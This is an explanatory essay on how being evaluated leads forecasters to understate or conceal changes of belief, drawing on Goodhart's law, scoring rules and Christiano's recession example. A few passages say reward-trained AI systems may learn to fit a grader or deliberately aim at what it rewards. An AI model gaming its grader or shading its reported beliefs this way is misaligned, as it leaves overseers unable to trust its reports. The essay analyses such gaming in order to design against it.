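# How evaluation leads agents to hide changes of belief, and how to design against it

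## Background: reported beliefs, and what happens when a measure becomes a target

Forecasters, analysts, advisers and some AI systems say how likely they think something is, and other people judge them partly by what they said. This gives them a reason to choose their statements for their effect on the people judging them. The reason is strongest when they change their minds, because a revised forecast can look like an admission that the first one was wrong. They may then understate the change or avoid leaving a record that would show it.

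For example, a city asks a forecaster whether its new tram line will open by the end of the year. On 1 March she thinks the chance is 75%, and says so. Later that month the line fails a safety test, and by 1 April she thinks the chance is 40%. She can now say 40%, say 65%, or say that the situation remains fluid and give no number.

Her *held belief* is the probability she actually assigns, which is 75% in March and 40% in April. Her *reported belief* is the probability she states. The city official who will decide whether to hire her again sees only the reports and, in January, whether the trams are running. He judges her partly on accuracy, but he may also notice whether she sounded sure and whether she kept changing her forecast.

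Her *belief path* is the sequence of probabilities she assigns to the question over time. *Sluggish updating* means that reports move less than the evidence warrants, whatever the cause. *Dishonest update reporting* is the narrower case in which her belief has changed but she knowingly doesn't change her report to match, such as when she says 65% while knowing that she thinks 40%.

The official plans bus timetables, so he wants a forecaster whose beliefs are a good guide to what will happen. The accuracy of her beliefs is his *target*, the quantity he cares about. He cannot observe it directly, so he uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, which might be a numerical score or just an impression that she is steady. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone rewards agents for doing well on the proxy.

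### Goodhart's law

The law began as a remark about central banking. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by steering some measure of the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with nominal incomes had been most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

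In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the law began as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He does offer an explanation for it, which he shares with the economist Robert Lucas. When the authorities change how they control people, people change their behaviour because they now have an incentive to meet the target. He adds that the authorities, having announced a target, want to show success and may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

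The regularity may have been real. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real relationships that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Steadiness might really go with skill among forecasters who aren't judged on it, but the official could learn little from that about forecasters who know he likes steadiness.

The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the spread of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (By "target" she means a figure to hit. That figure is a proxy for the target in another sense, which is whatever the manager wanted the figure to indicate.) Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

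Goodhart treats her sentence as a restatement of his, but they differ in ways that affect how to apply them. His is about a relationship between two quantities when a controller changes one in the hope of moving the other. Hers is about how well a measure tells people apart, which is closer to the forecaster's case. His also describes a tendency, while hers is absolute and doesn't allow for a measure that loses only some of its value under pressure.

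### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither wording explains why the relationship breaks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples include wind gauges and school tests, but it is easy to construct a forecasting example for each mechanism.

Regressional Goodhart arises from noise in the measure, even when nobody cheats. Suppose 500 people enter a tournament of twenty questions and the organiser hires whoever comes top. The winner is probably skilled and was almost certainly lucky. In the simplest model, the proxy M equals the target G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. If skill and luck are both normally distributed and vary equally across the entrants, the organiser should expect the winner's true advantage over the average entrant to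 be half of what the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem, although *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount the score for luck.

Hiring the top scorer is still the organiser's best bet in that model, but it may not be if the noise has a different distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. The result changes if the noise follows a power law, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and has a thicker tail than the target. Proxy and target then become negatively correlated among the top scores, so past some point a higher score suggests a lower value of the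 target.

In the extremal variant, the evaluator selects cases outside the range where anyone observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Suppose that people on a forecasting platform who revise every week do better than people who never revise. The organiser concludes that revising is a mark of quality and recruits the accounts with the most revisions. The top accounts belong to people who change their numbers every hour in response to headlines. The pattern held for ordinary users, but it gives no evidence about people who revise this often. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change at the edge of the range is sharp.

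Causal failure requires the evaluator to intervene. Suppose accurate forecasters tend to write long explanations because hours of research produce both the accuracy and the length. If an organiser then requires 500 words with every forecast, this directly changes the proxy, length, without increasing the research, and length no longer shows who did the work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against an automated grader, describes nearly the same case. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a grader may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its grades then produces longer answers that are no better.

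The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own aims. The official makes it known that he values steady forecasters, and the forecaster, who now believes 40%, reports 65%. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formulation, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the evaluator's metric. Our forecaster keeps whatever interest in accuracy she had and gains an interest in looking steady. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases like this, where the evaluator's own incentive causes the problem, cobra effects, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. They distinguish these from cases where the agent already had a conflicting goal and uses its knowledge of the metric to pursue it.

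Hiding a change of belief is mainly an adversarial problem, because the person being evaluated chooses the numbers that the evaluator reads. The other mechanisms still apply. For example, luck affects a forecaster's score whether or not she distorts her reports, and an evaluator who forgets this may mistake noise for gaming.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, given what happened to the monetary targets, but it makes no difference to someone designing an evaluation, who has to deal with noise whatever it is called. The first is stronger, because "adversarial" suggests scheming, and some agents end up fitting a measure without scheming.

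### Planned and selected gaming

Consider a research institute that promotes analysts who seldom reverse themselves. Some of its analysts notice this and begin to shade their updates. That is planned gaming: the agent knows the measure and picks its reports to suit. Other analysts are stubborn by temperament. They report exactly what they think, they think it for too long, and the institute promotes them too. Ten years later the senior staff revises too little, and a reader of the published forecasts could not easily say who is shading and who is stubborn. The stubborn analysts are a case of selected gaming, in which selection or training has shaped an agent to fit the measure and the agent has planned nothing. (The word "gaming" is a little unfair to them.)

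Training an AI system on rewards is a selection process in this sense, because it adjusts the model towards whatever outputs earned more reward. If small revisions earned more, the model will come to make small revisions, even if it does not represent the grader or the fact that it has one. A capable model may also work out what the grader is looking for and aim at that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this second possibility aside because it judged the models in its experiments not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and it warned that its results might break down once models were. That judgment was about models in 2022, so it does not show that later models are incapable of such strategies.

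Evidence about both people and AI systems includes planned and selected gaming, and the two need different remedies. Suppose the official convinces the forecaster that he will not hold revisions against her. If she was planning her reports around his opinion, she can start reporting 40% immediately. The promise does not help the stubborn analyst, who is not withholding a better estimate. The institute would have to change whom it promotes, or teach its analysts to weigh evidence better. Planned gaming creates a gap between held and reported belief. Selected gaming may leave no gap, because the pressure has shaped the belief itself. It can also create a gap that the agent never intended, for instance in a model whose training has changed its answers more than whatever it internally computes about the question.

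### Scoring a single forecast

One obvious response is to judge the forecaster by a score instead of by impressions. Weather forecasters were the first to be scored this way, but their early scores had the same problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained of forecasters "playing the system", who could find it easier to analyse how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, at least for forecasts stated as probabilities.

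A forecaster reports a probability r that an event will happen. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the two, (r − y)². The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. Lower is better for both. The March forecast of 75% would score as follows.

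| Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The line opens in time | (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 | −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.288 |
| The line does not open in time | (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 | −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.386 |

The two scores penalize confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who says 99% and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Her logarithmic score is about 4.6, and it would grow without limit as her forecast approached 100%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively.

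Published Brier scores follow different conventions. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his numbers are twice those of the formula above. His example has ten forecasts and three rainy days. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42 (0.095 and 0.21 on the modern scale). Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), also reverse the sign so that higher is better.

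Both scores are *proper scoring rules*: an agent expects its best score by reporting the belief it holds. If every other report gives a worse expected score, the rule is *strictly proper*, and both of these are. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. An agent that holds belief p and reports r expects a score of

p(r − 1)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on the report. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the best report is p.

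Many scores that seem reasonable fail this test. One is the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. Its expected value is p + r(1 − 2p), a straight line in r, so the best report is always at one end. A forecaster who believes 40% would do best to report 0%. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if, under the Brier score, he reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

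The proof also shows that a misreport raises the forecaster's expected Brier score by the square of the gap between her report and her belief. In April she believes the probability is 40%. Reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.24, and reporting 65% gives 0.3025, which is worse by 0.0625. A small misreport makes very little difference; reporting 45% would add 0.0025. The proof assumes that she wants only a low score. This is one of several assumptions that can fail in practice, and it fails here because she also wants the official to hire her again.

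## What an evaluated forecaster gains by hiding a change of mind

If the tram forecaster says 65% when she believes 40%, she worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0625. She may say it anyway if she values the official's good opinion more than that difference in score. This interest in being thought able, separate from any interest in being accurate, is a *reputational concern*. In *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives an example of how it distorts forecasts.

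In January, Bob says there is a 75% chance of a recession this summer. By February he believes 50%. If he says so, he expects people to think he is waffling, and he won't get credit for January even if the recession comes. If he sticks with 75%, he has an even chance of looking smarter than Alice, who was more doubtful. He could also stick with 75% for now and lower it later. People would then mark him down for a bad forecast in February, but he thinks this is little worse than what they would think of him for backing down today.

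If people care only about Bob's January forecast, he does best to stay at 75%, and if they care only about his February forecast, he does best to go straight to 50%. Christiano thinks it is more realistic that they care about both, so Bob's best report is somewhere in between, perhaps 70%.

Christiano suggests judging a January forecast before anyone knows whether the recession happened, because a person's own later beliefs can be a more reliable yardstick than the outcome. Suppose Bob's February belief q is calibrated, meaning that events he gives probability q happen with that frequency. His January forecast r then has an expected Brier score of (r − q)² + q(1 − q), as before, where the second term is due to luck. An evaluator who compares January with February leaves out the luck and doesn't have to wait for the summer. But Bob supplies q, so he can make his January forecast look perfect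 by repeating 75% in February.

### Bob's best report

The following formula is an illustration and does not come from Christiano. Suppose Bob picks the report r that minimises

(r − 0.5)² + k(r − 0.75)².

The first term is what a misreport adds to his expected Brier score. The second is a movement penalty, the standing he loses by moving away from January's 75%, and k is how much that matters to him compared with accuracy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

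r = (0.5 + 0.75k) / (1 + k).

Bob reports 50% with k = 0, 62.5% with k = 1, and Christiano's 70% with k = 4. The table shows his expected loss at k = 4, including the 0.25 that comes from uncertainty about the recession itself.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Movement penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3125 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| 70% | 0.2900 | 0.0100 | 0.3000 |
| 65% | 0.2725 | 0.0400 | 0.3125 |
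| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.5000 |

Honesty is the worst of these four options for Bob, although it gives him the best Brier score.

Now suppose that no more news arrives, Bob goes on believing 50%, and each month people measure his movement from his latest report. He says 70% in February, 66% in March and about 63% in April, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each time. The first report within five points of his belief comes in September, when the summer is over. (This Bob takes one month at a time. One who planned ahead would also consider how today's report affects next month's penalty.)

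Christiano points out that such a path is predictable. Anyone who sees Bob go from 75% to 70% should expect his real estimate to be lower still and his reports to keep falling. An evaluator who knows k can calculate Bob's belief from his report r as (1 + k)r − 0.75k. At k = 4 and r = 0.7, that is 3.5 − 3, or 50%.

This calculation is very sensitive to small errors. If the evaluator thinks k is 3, he gets 55%. If Bob rounds his reports to the nearest 5%, a report of 70% could come from any belief between about 38% and 62%. Bob also has a reason to prevent the calculation, because anyone who can work out his belief from his 70% report will see the 25-point drop he was trying to hide.

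The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. A squared penalty is tiny for small changes, so Bob inches toward his actual belief. If people instead penalised every change by a flat 0.15, he would keep saying 75% until his belief fell below about 36%, then jump straight to it. Christiano thinks behaviour like this is also quite common, with forecasters doubling down until they can no longer defend the old number. He considers it even more harmful than inching. It is also harder to spot, because the forecast stays the same for most of the period.

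### Saying nothing

Bob has had to give a number so far, but he might prefer to decline, as the tram forecaster could by calling the situation fluid. People may then think him evasive or stop consulting him. Suppose this counts as a fixed loss on the same scale as the Brier score. When Bob believes 50%, he expects to lose 0.25 by reporting if there is no movement penalty and 0.30 if there is one. So if he loses between 0.25 and 0.30 by declining, the movement penalty makes him decline when he would otherwise have reported.

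Larger changes of mind make this worse. Suppose a run of good economic news lowers Bob's belief to 20%. Without the penalty, he would report 20%, with an expected loss of only 0.16. With the penalty, his best report is 64% and his expected loss is about 0.40. If staying silent carries a loss of 0.35, he will report 70% when he believes 50%, but he will say nothing when he believes 20%. He switches from reporting to silence at a belief of about 37%. The evaluator therefore doesn't hear about the biggest revisions, which are probably the ones he most needs to know about.

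In principle he could learn from Bob's silence, because Bob would go quiet only if he put the probability below 37%. In practice forecasters also go quiet because they are busy or have nothing to add, so Bob's silence doesn't prove that he changed his mind. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* notes that people in the bottom tenth of a public ranking may also prefer to stop forecasting altogether. An evaluator looking at the gap in the record can't easily tell whether a forecaster stopped to avoid a low score or to avoid showing a change of mind.

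### Is there really a penalty for moving?

The US National Hurricane Center is open about limiting changes to its forecasts to protect its credibility. In *Tropical Cyclone Track Overview, Challenges, and Forecast Philosophy* (Brennan, 2017), a talk to a hurricane conference, one of its forecasters explained that the previous official forecast strongly constrains the next, and that big changes can damage the Center's credibility if it then has to reverse them. Its forecasters therefore normally change a storm's predicted track in small increments, and they are often slower than their computer models to reflect a big shift. Brennan acknowledged that this may make the official forecasts slightly less accurate than a consensus of the models.

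He also described a case where caution helped. On 6 July 2005 the official forecast had Hurricane Dennis heading for the western Florida panhandle. Six hours later the models shifted sharply west, and the forecasters nudged their track into Alabama. Within another twelve hours most of the models had shifted back, which left the official track near the middle of them and close to where the storm went. A single run of the models is noisy evidence, so the forecasters may never have fully believed the westward shift, and a forecast that lags behind the models can still match what the forecasters believe.

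The National Hurricane Center's overall record doesn't suggest that this habit does much damage. According to preliminary figures in the *NHC Verification Report Preview*, the Center's track forecasts beat every individual model in 2024 and changed less from one cycle to the next than the global models did. The *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* again showed that the official forecasts were steadier than most models, though a few experimental models had lower errors at some forecast periods. Neither comparison shows how well the same forecasters would have done without the constraint. They differ from Bob mainly in that they announce what they are doing, so an emergency planner can allow for it.

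Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar policy. They say they change a rating only when they are unlikely to have to reverse it soon afterwards. Löffler (2002), in *Avoiding the rating bounce*, built a formal model of the rating process and found that this policy explains why real ratings seldom change, why they lag behind changes in the borrower's default risk, and why one change helps to predict the next, as it did when Bob moved from 70% to 66% to 63%.

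In a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while low-skill forecasters tended to confirm their first judgement or make occasional large revisions. An employer who learns this may reasonably infer that large revisions suggest low skill, and start to penalise them. But the accurate forecasters made small updates because their beliefs changed by small amounts. Bob's belief has fallen by 25 points, so he can make a small update only by misreporting what he believes.

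Changing one's mind can also win respect. *On the value of changing your mind* argues that nothing shows a commitment to the truth better than giving up a belief because of the evidence when doing so will probably harm one's own interests, because this does the most to rule out an ulterior motive. If Bob's audience thought this way, k would be smaller and might even be negative. With a negative k, Bob would exaggerate his change of mind, reporting about 44% at k = −0.2. The argument also depends on the change being against the person's interests. Once an employer starts rewarding people for changing their minds, a change of mind is weaker evidence of a commitment to the truth, because people may do it for the reward.

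### From shading to concealment

Christiano's Bob misstates his belief but still leaves a trail of numbers. One published reply to Christiano argues that people like Bob will go further, and will try to prevent anyone from having a trail to follow. The argument has four premises:

1. Bob cares only about how people judge him, and lying costs him nothing unless someone catches him.
2. People judge him at least partly by impression, and not purely by a formula such as a proper scoring rule.
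3. They punish mistakes and inconsistencies more than they reward good forecasts, and they can punish only what they can identify.
4. The more they know about his belief path, the more mistakes and inconsistencies they can identify.

Bob therefore wants to keep his belief path private. He will avoid clear statements, phrase the ones he has to make so that he can deny them later, and try to get rid of old records. He will even resist common knowledge of what has happened in the world, since any agreed fact might conflict with something he said. All of this is *concealment*, which means avoiding, blurring or destroying the record from which someone could reconstruct a belief path.

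Assuming that people can lie without difficulty or discomfort is too strong for most people, since many dislike lying and many are bad at it. But Bob can hide a lot without saying anything false. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* discusses a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. A listener who starts with even odds and takes these flips for a fair sample should now favour the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker reported every head and left out every tail, the odds should instead be 16 to 1 in favour of the tails-biased coin. Bob can do the same in February by listing only the indicators that still point to a recession. The argument therefore holds as long as people can leave out evidence with little difficulty or discomfort, which is a much more plausible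 assumption.

According to the reply, if human judgement plays any part in how people evaluate Bob, it will overwhelm his wish to be precise. The illustration above does not support such an absolute claim. At k = 0.1, where accuracy counts ten times as much as keeping his forecast unchanged, Bob reports 52% when he believes 50%, and few evaluators would mind. Timing does favour the claim, though. The recession question resolves once, months from now, and the result depends a good deal on luck, whereas Bob's colleagues will react to his change of mind this afternoon. The accuracy score may therefore have little influence on Bob even if it officially carries a lot of weight.

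Some evidence about which failures people punish comes from a company rather than a person. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, studied how the share price of Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, responded to the agency's rating decisions between 1998 and 2010. Its shares fell by an average of 0.41% on the 90 days when it reversed a rating change from the previous three months, and together these losses came to 31% of the company's market value. Investors did not consistently punish Moody's when a borrower defaulted within six months of having a good ("investment-grade") rating.

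This supports the claim that visible inconsistency hurts a forecaster. It fits less well with the reply's further claim that avoiding mistakes matters even more to Bob than consistency does, since a default soon after a good rating seems about as provable a mistake as an agency can make. The data include only 42 default days, however, so the estimate for them is less certain. Investors also have practical reasons to dislike reversals. Some bond contracts and portfolio rules force them into costly trades when a rating changes, so some of the fall in the share price may have nothing to do with Moody's looking foolish. Löffler offers two explanations of his own for the pattern. The agencies, borrowers and fund managers may be colluding, or the market may overestimate how much a reversal reveals about the quality of ratings.

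A record shows Bob's successes as well as his failures. In Christiano's story, Bob sticks to 75% because he hopes to look smarter than Alice if the recession comes. He can't do that if nobody remembers what he said in January, so destroying the whole record would protect him from blame but also deny him credit. He would rather edit the record once he knows the outcome, keeping the forecasts that came true and deleting the others. A forecaster as good as Alice may want a complete record, because it shows that she is better than Bob. Forecasters therefore gain most from concealment when they expect the full record to make them look bad, or when their audience punishes failures much more than it rewards successes.

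It is hard to know how often people destroy such records, but records do change after the fact. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of a widely used database of stock analysts' recommendations, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched entries differed from one copy to the next. Some recommendations had changed, some entries had appeared or vanished, and some had lost the analyst's name. The changes clustered by the analyst's reputation, the broker's size and status, and how bold the recommendation was. The apparent cause was errors in handling the data, and although the pattern looks like what Bob would want, it doesn't by itself show that any analyst asked for a change. An evaluator should still keep his own dated copy of the forecasts, even if he trusts the forecasters.

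### Whether Bob knows he is doing it

The reply treats Bob as a schemer. A reader who later reviewed it objected that this misrepresents Christiano, who expected the incentive to produce "unconscious bias rather than conscious misrepresentation". Christiano presented Bob's behavior as strategy because that is a convenient way to describe an incentive, without claiming that people like Bob consciously reason this way.

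The reader pointed out that the discussion had conflated sluggish updating in general with the two different situations it covers. In sluggish updating, the evidence supports 50%, the incentives favour 70%, and Bob says 70%. If Bob believes 50%, this is dishonest update reporting. But he may have talked himself into 70%, in which case he is reporting what he believes. The reply's author had accepted a version of this distinction in an earlier discussion, agreeing that almost everyone really does update too slowly and that this isn't dishonest.

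Which situation is typical remains an open question, and both sides seem to rely mainly on personal observation. Christiano had made a related argument two years earlier in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (Christiano, 2016), suggesting that a strong desire to look good, combined with a limited ability to lie, can explain many apparent biases. A person who can't convincingly say 70% while believing 50% can get the same benefit by coming to believe 70%. If that is right, the difficulty of lying shifts some of the pressure on Bob from his reports to his beliefs.

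The evaluator can apply the formula for recovering Bob's belief in both situations, but the answer means different things. If Bob is shading, the 50% is what he thinks. If he has persuaded himself, it is an estimate of what he would think without the pressure, and he would sincerely deny that he believes it. A promise of confidentiality would work only if Bob is shading, but a Bob who has persuaded himself might well lower his forecast if someone pointed the habit out to him. Christiano thought that becoming aware of the habit was one way to counter it.

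### Christiano's remedies

Christiano considered three ways to reduce the problem, and the reply rejects them all. The simplest is to judge Bob on all his forecasts together and ignore that he changed them, which in the illustration means the evaluator tries to set k to zero. The reply objects that this throws away vital information, and that even if some people managed it, others would still punish Bob for changing his mind.

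But this information is less useful than it seems. A change of forecast is an early sign of how good the January forecast was only if Bob reports the change honestly, and he won't if people use it against him. Removing part of the movement penalty still helps a little. If half of it comes from Bob's employer and half from other people, and the employer drops its half, k falls from 4 to 2 and Bob reports about 67% instead of 70%. The improvement would be larger if Bob cared mostly about his employer's opinion, as many forecasters probably do.

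Another idea is for people to predict how other people's beliefs will change. Alice might say in February that Bob will be down to 65% by April, and get credit if he is. This would reward whoever noticed that Bob was lowering his estimate predictably, and give Bob a reason to lower it all at once. Christiano wrote that the idea "literally wouldn't work" and called it "a recipe for epistemic catastrophe", and the reply adds that it is convoluted and unnatural. One problem is that Bob controls the number Alice is predicting, so he can make her wrong by refusing to change it.

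Christiano was also wary of the last remedy, social disapproval of sluggish updating. He thought people might rationally respond by not updating at all, which is much worse. He also disliked fighting one distorting incentive with another, since that works only if the two balance exactly, and thought it safer to remove the original incentive. He noted that honest forecasts can drift in ways that look sluggish, so some honest forecasters would face disapproval.

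In the illustration, Bob could stop updating if people also penalized small revisions. If k stays at 4 and people add a penalty of 0.02 whenever he revises by less than 15 points, because they regard small revisions as foot-dragging, his loss from saying 70% rises from 0.30 to 0.32. Revising to 60% avoids the added penalty but gives him a loss of 0.35. His loss from staying at 75% is still 0.3125, the lowest of the three, so he doesn't revise.

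The evaluator can also no longer work out what Bob thinks. Before the new penalty, each belief led to a different report, so the evaluator could infer from a report of 70% that Bob believed 50%. Now Bob reports 75% for any belief from about 44% to 100%. This is the reply's main objection to the remedy. Predictable distortion is fairly easy to correct, but the reply warns that a forecaster who faces several opposing penalties will game them in a way nobody can decode.

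A much heavier penalty might force Bob to make large revisions, but it would also have to leave honest small revisions alone. An evaluator who could tell those from Bob's wouldn't need the penalty.

### Firing Bob

To get accurate numbers from someone willing to lie strategically, the reply recommends paying him by the logarithmic score or making him bet in a prediction market, and letting nothing else count. Where that is impossible, the evaluator should try to convince Bob that honest updates will be rewarded, and then work backwards from what he says to what he probably believes. The evaluator could also give Bob a stake in the accuracy of the group's forecasts, but according to the reply, outside very small groups there is probably not enough of a stake to share. The illustration suggests why, since accuracy would have to matter to Bob sixteen times as much as it does now to bring his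 report down from 70% to 55% with the movement penalty unchanged.

According to the reply, if all this fails, the organisation made its mistake much earlier, when it accepted that Bob was working to look good. It should have chosen people who care about the truth, encouraged them to keep caring, and fired Bob as soon as it noticed what he was doing. The reply's author once worked at a financial firm that told new employees on their first day that any lie, including one about a probability estimate, would get them fired. By this account, the firm had no trouble with people like Bob, although subtler distortions remained and some arose in response to the rule. This is one person's recollection of one firm, and a trading firm has the advantage that a bad estimate soon loses money.

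The rule is hard to apply elsewhere because dishonesty is hard to prove. Bob's 70% is a respectable forecast, and other economists may sincerely hold it. To show that he lied, his employer needs evidence that he believed 50% when he said 70%, such as a message to a friend or a bet on his own account. Bob knows this, so the threat of dismissal gives him a strong reason not to write down what he thinks. The reasoning in the reply itself implies that harsher punishment for provable dishonesty makes concealment more valuable. The rule also doesn't stop Bob from saying as little as possible without saying anything false.

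It also can't deter a Bob who has persuaded himself of 70%, because he doesn't think he is lying. If Christiano's earlier argument is correct, a strict rule against lying may produce more people who deceive themselves this way, since sincere error would be the only safe way left to look consistent. An employer could instead dismiss anyone whose forecasts persistently move too slowly. That would catch both the Bob who lies and the Bob who deceives himself, without the employer having to know what he believed, provided that the employer could tell from a record of forecasts that they had moved too slowly.

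## How to check a record of forecasts for sluggish updating

Bob's employer has his recession forecasts on file: 75% in January, 70% in February, 66% in March and 63% in April. Bob believed the chance was 50% from February on, so he should have gone lower at once. But his employer doesn't know what he believed and can't infer it from the predictable decline, because honest forecasts often follow the same pattern.

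### Why honest forecasts can drift

The case against Bob depends on the *martingale property*, which is that a rational agent's current probability equals its expectation of its future probability. If Bob expects to assign a probability of 60% next month, averaged over everything he might learn by then, he has grounds to assign 60% today.

The property restricts only the average change in a forecast. In March the tram forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the line will open on time, and the safety test is still to come. She would raise her forecast to 80% if the line passed and lower it to 40% if it failed. For those two forecasts to average 75%, she must give the line a 7 in 8 chance of passing. Her forecast will therefore probably rise, but she would be wrong to raise it now, because a fall, though only one-seventh as likely as a rise, would be seven times as large.

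Gregory Lewis makes this point in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replying to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a sane person's beliefs would follow a "random epistemic walk". In a symmetric random walk, the next step is as likely to go up as down. Any such walk has the martingale property, but beliefs can have that property without moving symmetrically, and Lewis thinks they seldom move symmetrically unless the forecaster is near 50%. For example, in January 2022 he might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also think the next news will probably favour him. Good news might then raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%, which averages out to 60% if good news is twice as likely.

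The drift can be especially strong on questions with a deadline. Christiano gives the example of an event that, if it is coming, has a 1% chance of showing a sign each day. Each day without a sign multiplies the odds by 0.99, so the odds halve about every 69 days. A forecaster who starts at 75% and sees no sign should be at 69% after 30 days, 62% after 60 and 55% after 90. Her record looks like Bob's, but steeper. But she can't move to 55% on the first day, because there is a 45% chance that a sign will appear within the 90 days and raise her forecast to 100%.

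If Bob's forecasts drift because he is waiting for signs that don't come, then on similar questions the signs should sometimes come, and his forecasts should jump. His employer can look for those jumps. A forecaster with dozens of slow declines and no jumps can't explain the declines this way.

A steady drift is still some evidence of sluggishness. Suppose the employer thinks that 30% of forecasters are sluggish, and that steady drifts are twice as common among them as among the rest. After seeing one drift, he should raise his probability that the forecaster is sluggish from 30% to 46%. On a question with a deadline, nearly everyone drifts, so a drift should hardly change his estimate.

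The employer might also be impressed by a colleague who was at 50% months before Bob got near it, but Lewis warns against this too. If the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, an overconfident forecaster says 99%, and nine of the events happen, the crowd ends up moving towards him nine times out of ten. But his average Brier score is worse, at 0.098 against the crowd's 0.090.

### Comparing later forecasts with outcomes

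Lewis suggests checking calibration instead, that is, whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply. If a forecaster's first forecasts are well calibrated and her later ones are increasingly underconfident, she is probably updating too little.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and good news raises her belief to 80%, but she reports only 65%. Of the events she forecasts this way, 80% will happen. With about 40 such forecasts, the 15-point gap is twice the standard error, which is enough to take seriously. If she held back by only 5 points, reporting 65% when she believed 70%, the employer would need about 360.

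The employer would also have to separate the forecasts she raised from those she lowered. On other questions she may start at 80%, get bad news that lowers her belief to 50%, and again report 65%. Half of these forecasts come true. If the two kinds are equally common, 65% of all her 65% forecasts come true, so she looks perfectly calibrated when he lumps them together.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

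*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that uses the whole path of a person's beliefs and doesn't require judging what the news was or how much it should have mattered. Someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. If she moves a lot and stays uncertain, she is overreacting. If she ends up certain after moving very little, she probably held back earlier.

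Let p be her belief now and q her next one. Her movement is (q − p)². Her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is also the Brier score she expects from an honest forecast. The reduction in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q), and a little algebra gives

movement − reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q).

By the martingale property, the expected value of p − q is zero whatever p is, so expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty over any number of steps. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves. If p is the first forecast, total movement over the life of the question should therefore average p(1 − p), whether the news came all at once or in many pieces.

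For example, suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, news takes her to 80% or 20% with equal chance, and then the question resolves. If she is honest, her first move is always 30 points, which contributes 0.3², or 0.09. Her last move, from 80%, is 20 points with probability 0.8 and 80 points with probability 0.2, which contributes 0.16 on average. The average is the same from 20%. The total is 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5, as it should.

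If she instead reports 65% or 35%, the first move contributes only 0.0225. The last move is larger because she has further to go, and it contributes 0.1825. The total is 0.205, which is too low. The employer can see this without knowing that the news justified 80%.

He has to wait for the outcome because the factor 2p − 1 is zero at 50%, so the test can't detect a mistake in a step that starts there. If he had compared movement with the reduction in uncertainty before the question resolved, he would have found 0.0225 for both.

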